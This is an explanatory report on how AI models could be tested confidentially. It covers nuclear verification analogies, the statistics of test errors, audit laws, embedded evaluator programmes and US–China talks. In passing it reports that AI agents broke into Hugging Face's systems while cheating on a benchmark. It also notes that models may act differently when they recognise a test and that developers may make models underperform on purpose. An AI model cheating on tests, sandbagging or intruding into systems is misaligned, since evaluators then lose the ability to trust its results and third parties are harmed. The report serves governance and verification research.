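Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem for decades. An inspector wants to confirm that an object awaiting dismantlement is a real warhead. Its radiation would show this, but a detailed measurement would also reveal how the host designs its weapons.

Engineers responded with the information barrier, a sealed device that takes the measurement and shows only a yes or no. Cankaya cites two examples, CIVET and TRIS. CIVET analysed detector data on simple hardware that both sides could inspect, using software they would develop together. TRIS used custom hardware for one narrow task, comparing a compressed radiation spectrum. According to Cankaya, three decades of effort produced no electronic system that both sides trusted beyond extremely simple chips. An AI server is far more complicated, so this history counts against any plan that requires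 both states to trust one.

In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to test a warhead without using electronics or recording the secret. A beam of neutrons passes through the warhead to a set of detectors. Before the test, the host secretly loads each detector with a count chosen so that a genuine warhead would bring it to a preset total.

For example, if a genuine warhead would add 300, 700 and 500 counts to three detectors, the host preloads them with 700, 300 and 500. After the test, all three read 1,000, apart from random variation, and the inspector learns nothing about the warhead's shape. If the host presents a fake with some material removed, more neutrons might reach the second detector and add 900 counts instead of 700. That detector would then read 1,200, which would expose the fake.

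The host could try to cheat by preloading the detectors to suit a fake warhead. It therefore has to prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector chooses at random which set to use on the suspect object and which on a warhead already known to be genuine. A host that prepared one false set would have a 50% chance of being caught in each round, and about a 97% chance of being caught within five rounds.

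A group at Princeton tested the idea in 2016 on patterns of steel and aluminium cubes, and the detectors distinguished matching patterns from altered ones. The experiment demonstrated the physics of the comparison, but it didn't involve a real warhead or two hostile governments.

The warhead test checks whether one object is the same as another. For a model, comparing hashes does this with very little computation. A capability test has to determine what a new model can do, and there is no genuine example to compare it with.

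A model is also harder to inspect than a warhead. Inspectors can seal a warhead, count it and watch workers take it apart, but the host can copy a model in minutes, so an inspector who watches the host delete one file learns nothing about any other copies. A model's behaviour also depends on the prompt and may change when the model recognises a test, whereas a warhead absorbs neutrons in the same way no matter who tests it. Generating a single token with a model that uses 16 billion parameters takes about 32 billion arithmetic operations, too many for the simple devices that warhead inspectors hoped to trust.

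In an AI test, the inspector also has secrets to protect, because the test loses most of its value once the host knows the questions. In the warhead test, the host can know everything about the inspector's method, since knowing how neutron beams work doesn't help it build a better fake.

The most useful lesson from the nuclear work may be to create and test verification methods together before treaties depend on them, as American and Soviet teams did during the Cold War. Two states could build a sealed test environment around an openly available model and harmless questions, then invite each other's experts to try to break it. They would find out whether the design works without either state risking a real secret.

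### What the questions give away

A government might refuse to take part because its test questions would reveal what it fears or knows. A rival that saw a question about an unpublished way to make a virus more dangerous would learn that the method exists, and might learn how it works from the answer key. A set of questions about one weakness in the electricity grid would reveal a target.

Harack and colleagues recognise a similar risk when one state uses its own intelligence to check a rival's description of its power grid. The rival might learn what the first state believes and how well it can spy. They also recommend that states keep parts of their evaluations secret so that rivals can't prepare for them.

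A sealed environment prevents only direct leaks. The host can also learn from the test results. Suppose a model fails a test covering ten subjects because of what it knows about one of them. The host could submit a series of versions, each with knowledge of half the remaining subjects removed. Each result would cut the list roughly in half, and after four tests the host would know which subject worried the inspector. The states can make this harder by limiting resubmissions and drawing new questions from every subject each time.

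They can also agree openly on the list of subjects. That gives away little, since every major government already knows that its rivals worry about biological weapons and cyberattacks. The damaging information is in the details, and an inspector can leave out the most secret ones. It could write difficult questions from published science, or test a skill that a weapon-maker would need, without naming the weapon.

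A test built from published science may miss a model that has learned a secret method, and the inspector's best specialists may be the only people who could have spotted it. But putting a classified method into a machine in a rival's building, relying on seals and guards to protect it, would be reckless with today's technology. The inspector should bring only questions it could accept the rival seeing, and leave the rest to its intelligence services.

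## Writing test results into laws and agreements

Even a sound test on trusted hardware has no effect until a law or an agreement attaches consequences to the result. The parties must agree on those terms before the test, because once they know the score, each side will favour the interpretation that benefits it.

In a hypothetical agreement, several countries try to keep commercial AI models from breaking into computer networks. An independent institute tests each new model on simulated networks, and national regulators act on the results.

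| What the agreement must fix | Terms in the example |
|---|---|
| Property and limit | With safeguards off and an agreed set of tools, a model must succeed in breaking into no more than 20% of small-office networks of a defined kind |
| Test and cut-off | The model attacks 100 simulated networks that its developer has never seen, and fails if it breaks into 21 or more |
| Author and reviewers | The institute builds the networks, and outside reviewers approve them before the institute receives the model |
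| Who receives the result | The regulator gets the score and a full report; the developer gets the score and a general description of the successful attacks; the public gets the verdict, the size of the test and its known error rates |
| Retests | Every year, and after any further training or new tool |
| Disputes | The developer has two weeks to appeal, and a neutral reviewer then regrades a sample of the log |
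| Failure | The model stays off the market while a second institute runs a different test; a second failure bans that version |
| Refusal | After 30 days, a refusal counts as a ban |

The limit and the cut-off need separate clauses. The limit applies to the model's true success rate, which nobody can observe directly. The cut-off applies to its score on 100 networks. A model with a true rate of 24% breaks the limit but would fail the test about 79% of the time. A model with a true rate of 14.5% is well within the limit but would still fail about 5% of the time. At exactly 20%, the chance of failing is about 44%. A lower cut-off would catch more models that break the limit, but it would also stop more models that comply. A larger test would reduce both kinds of error but use up more secret material.

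The agreement also has to say who chooses the institute and who pays it. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, Miles Brundage of AVERI has raised the possibilities of pooled industry funding and of a rule that lets audited companies pay for an audit but not choose the auditor. He cites financial auditing as a warning of what happens when auditors come to depend on the companies they examine.

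*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends giving the full report to the company's board, its executives and, in some cases, regulators, while the public gets a summary. That works for an ordinary audit, but in a confidential test the full log contains the evaluator's questions, so the developer's board can't have it. The questions can also leak from a regulator that holds the log. The parties could keep the log encrypted and decrypt it only for an appeal.

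A test result applies only to the version tested, so a yearly test isn't enough. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that every finding state its assumptions and lapse automatically when any of them stops being true.

### How often a failure means a violation

Suppose 1,000 models are tested and 100 of them break the limit. The test flags 80% of those 100 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 900. These rates are close to those of the 24% and 14.5% models above.

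| | Break the limit | Within the limit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Passed | 20 | 855 | 875 |

Of 125 flagged models, 80 (64%) are violators, so if a regulator banned every flagged model, more than a third of the bans would be mistaken. Of 875 models that passed, 20 (2.3%) are violators.

These percentages depend heavily on how common violations are. If only 10 of the 1,000 models broke the limit, the test would flag 8 of them and about 50 others, and a flagged model would be a violator only 14% of the time. The parties won't know the true share in advance, but they can estimate it later. If p is the share of violators and f is the share of models that the test flags, then:

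f = 0.8p + 0.05(1 − p), so p = (f − 0.05)/0.75

With 12.5% of models flagged, p is 10%. The estimate is only as accurate as the two error rates, which the institute has to measure on reference models. The test will also catch fewer than 80% of models whose developers deliberately make them underperform.

A second test helps if its errors are independent of the first test's. It would flag 64 of the 80 violators that the first test caught, but only about 2 of the 45 compliant models that the first test wrongly flagged. About 97% of the models that failed both tests would be violators. However, requiring a model to fail both tests would miss 16 violators that the first test caught.

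Running the same test again may add nothing. A new set of 100 networks corrects errors that come from luck in the choice of networks, but not errors caused by a fault in the test itself. If the institute's software leaves a password in an open file on every simulated network, a model that finds it will fail the test each time, even if it has no skill at breaking in. If all 45 false alarms have causes like this, the share of violators stays at 64% however often the institute repeats the test. If half of the 45 fail again and the second test catches 64 violators, the share rises only to 74%. The second test should therefore come from different authors and use different grading software.

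| A regulator stops a model if it: | Violators stopped, of 100 | Other models stopped, of 900 | Violators as a share of stopped models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails one test | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| Fails the first test and an independent second one | 64 | 2 | 97% |
| Fails the first test and at least one of two further independent tests | 77 | 4 | 95% |
| Fails either of two independent tests | 96 | 88 | 52% |
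| Fails the same faulty test twice | 80 | 45 | 64% |

The third rule looks best for most purposes. It catches most of the violators that a single confirmatory test would clear, and it needs only about 1,184 tests for 1,000 models because most models pass the first test. A regulator might prefer the fourth rule for a danger so serious that missing a violator is far worse than delaying a harmless product.

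The error rates also determine how the agreement should treat a refusal to be tested. Under the two-test rule in the example, a developer that knows its model breaks the limit has a 64% chance of a ban if it submits the model. If the penalty for refusing is less than 64% as severe as a ban, the developer will refuse. Treating a refusal as a ban removes that incentive. However, a developer sometimes has a good reason to refuse, such as a newly published attack on the chip that would hold the weights. The agreement could let a neutral reviewer excuse the developer from one testing arrangement if the developer accepts another, such as a test on its own premises.

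### Auditing a company and testing its model

No law yet contains anything as specific as this invented example. Existing rules mostly concern compliance audits, in which an outsider checks whether a company did what a law or its own safety policy required. In the example, a compliance auditor would check that the developer submitted every model and waited for the verdict before selling it, while the institute would count break-ins.

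A compliance audit and a test of the model can each miss what the other finds. A company may follow all its procedures and still release a dangerous model because its policy set a lax limit. Another company may skip a required test and release a harmless model. A compliance auditor who reads a company's computing records might also discover an undeclared model, which testing the declared model would not reveal.

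According to MINT Research, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission an independent compliance audit every year and publish a summary. An auditor might do much of this by reading documents and interviewing staff, with no secret questions to protect. The law therefore gives developers a reason to want safe ways of showing outsiders their records, but creates less demand for tests that hide the prompts.

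The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models comes closer to model testing. Companies that sign it must make sure qualified independent evaluators get adequate access, information and time, but a developer and an evaluator can easily disagree about what is "adequate". Carly Tryens of AVERI, whose report on the Gemini pilot is summarised by MINT Research, objects that such rules call for security and privacy in audits but give little guidance on how to achieve them. AVERI endorsed the Illinois bill and has a stake in the debate.

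The US government may eventually provide technical guidance. In March 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed a research agreement with OpenMined on evaluations in which the model, the data or the benchmark must stay secret. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) lists intellectual property, data protection and national security among the reasons for secrecy. The two organisations will use PySyft, and their findings will inform voluntary standards. The agreement doesn't require any developer to have its models tested, but a future law could refer to a standard based on those findings.

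*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that describe how much an auditor has to take on trust. The costs of these levels are rough estimates.

| Level | Duration and auditors | What it can detect | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; one organisation | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | Deliberate concealment, and abilities that need sophisticated elicitation | $300,000–$600,000 |
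| AAL-2, moderate | Months; accredited auditors | Negligence and cherry-picked results | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several accredited auditors | Most concealment, including major hidden training runs | Compromised hardware, or collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independently chosen teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

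AAL-1 combines a short test of the model with a review of documents, and the higher levels cover much more of the company. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. A double-blind test can still rank low on this scale. AVERI saw only the Gemini model's answers, which is typical of AAL-1, although the enclave protected AVERI's prompts better than an ordinary interface would. The paper does call for secure test environments that keep the developer from watching or influencing a test.

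AAL-4 is the level meant for treaties, including a possible agreement between the US and China. Its audit teams must have no shared dependencies, for the same reason that a confirmatory test must not share the first test's faults. The paper, published in January 2026, described AAL-4 as infeasible at the time but possible by late 2027 if serious investment began soon. Harack and colleagues think that verifying rules on AI in data centres could be possible within a few years, also on the condition of serious effort. Brundage worked on both papers.

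### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

While legislators were writing rules for audits, two companies began letting evaluators into their offices. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. In September, Anthropic promised outside evaluators access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same.

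Anthropic announced in October that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, company computers, office space and much the same tools as its own risk assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish some safety-relevant information because it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. Evaluators are meant to see that information and publish their reasoned conclusions without revealing it.

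Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators, and METR is the only one in the top tier, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's approval before they publish. Anthropic also pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, although the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators had written an open letter opposing this kind of commercial tie.

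OpenAI followed in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies models' internals. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its work looks more like consulting than independent evaluation. Apollo and Transluce have disclosed their terms in the most detail. The table draws on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and on the Apollo terms that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

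| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk assessors, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and approved staff | A handful of models and selected internal tests; OpenAI decides on further requests |
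| What the company can keep out of the report | Information in narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable; staff statements that OpenAI won't confirm, unless Apollo can establish them independently | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| What the evaluator can do about it | Say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified | Say how redactions and refusals limited its conclusions | Report which requests OpenAI declined; appeal to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also receives the full report |

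These contracts contain several of the terms that the invented agreement needed, including rules on who receives the result and, for Transluce, a procedure for disputes. But they set no threshold at which a finding would oblige either company to stop training or delay a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned in September that such evaluations may not achieve much if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

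Critics mostly objected to the limits on access at OpenAI. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that none of them could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied in the same piece that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz is glad that the pilot exists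 and thinks the assessors are good choices, but insists that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise.

Neither programme appears to protect both sides' secrets. The published terms protect the company's secrets, and the evaluators work on its premises with its equipment. Transluce may run some of its own tests, but on infrastructure that OpenAI supplies, so OpenAI could presumably read them. That matters more to the owner of a secret benchmark than to evaluators who have come to study training records. Sealed tests and this kind of access could also support each other. A sealed test can't show whether the developer loaded its most capable model, but a team with access to the company's records might be able to confirm it.

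### The White House accord and the US–China talks

Anthropic and OpenAI both link their programmes to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they and other AI companies signed in September 2026. Anthropic says the companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI describes its own commitment as independent assessment of its safety controls. Checking controls is closer to a compliance audit than a test of what a model can do. The accord is voluntary, and nothing in these accounts suggests that it covers hidden prompts or sealed tests.

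In the same month, the US and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said the two governments would set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents, and that he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), by the Russian state outlet Sputnik). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports the same aims, along with Bessent's warning that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences.

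Exchanging best practices is a much smaller step than testing each other's models, because each government could describe how it measures error rates or elicits abilities without showing the other any test questions or models. The exchange could still be useful later, since two states that have never compared methods will find it hard to agree on a cut-off.

The presidents met in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Donald Trump also said that the US opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. As of early December 2026, neither government had publicly proposed any test of the other's models.

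### Whether confidential tests make agreements more likely

Supporters argue that having to reveal secrets is one of the main drawbacks of any agreement, and that private tests reduce it. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that the US and China could check each other's compliance with a treaty without giving up their secrets. Companies might also save money, because one set of verification tools could serve corporate standards, national laws and international agreements. In a hypothetical case, a state would gain 10 units from mutual restraint but lose 15 if a rival learned how its model works. Open inspection would leave it 5 units worse off, so it would refuse. It should accept a private test if it thinks the chance of a leak is below two-thirds and has no other objection.

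Harack thinks the method from the 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK institute could work at scale today. That goes too far, since the trial used GPT-2 and five rows of data. But Harack limits the claim to commercial models and material of low to medium sensitivity, and says it might be foolhardy to rely on current enclaves against a great power.

Companies might want the same assurance from one another. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a research meeting organised by FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, notes that OpenAI has suggested a coordinated slowdown at critical moments, and that leaders at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have said they would prefer to slow down together. No company wants to slow down while its rivals continue, so each would need credible evidence that the others had stopped. A capability test can show that a submitted model stays within a limit, but not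 that a rival has stopped training the model's successor.

The first objection is that tests may give false assurance. In the worked example, 20 models that break the limit pass the first test and go on sale with an official verdict in their favour. A signature from a secure chip could make that verdict look more certain than it is. A test may also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. The agents attacked during an internal evaluation, which supports this argument. According to MINT Research, even the outside researchers who investigated the attack had agreed with OpenAI on a scope that excluded how the behaviour arose in training.

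These objections apply more to a pass than to a failure. An agreement can reduce the problem by requiring the verdict to be published with its error rates and a list of the development stages the test didn't cover.

Tests may also reveal which of two rival states is ahead. If both take the same test and only one state's model exceeds the capability limit, both learn that this model is the more capable one in that field. The state that is behind may then race to catch up or leave the agreement. The two could instead release only a joint verdict, either "both within the limit" or "not both". If both are within the limit, the verdict doesn't reveal which model is better. If the verdict is "not both", a state that knows its own model is within the limit can work out that its rival's isn't. Test results can also make a race less intense, if a state that feared it was far behind learns that its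 rival hasn't crossed the limit either.

Events in late 2026 suggest that concerns about secrecy are not always what prevents an agreement. Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access using contracts and company laptops, without any new way to hide METR's tests. It withheld its models' architecture, which it might share if technical protection were better. For the United States and China, the immediate obstacle is that they haven't agreed on any limit for a test to check. Confidential testing is more likely to be useful first under the EU code, where developers have already accepted a duty to give evaluators access but still have to work out how to do it safely.
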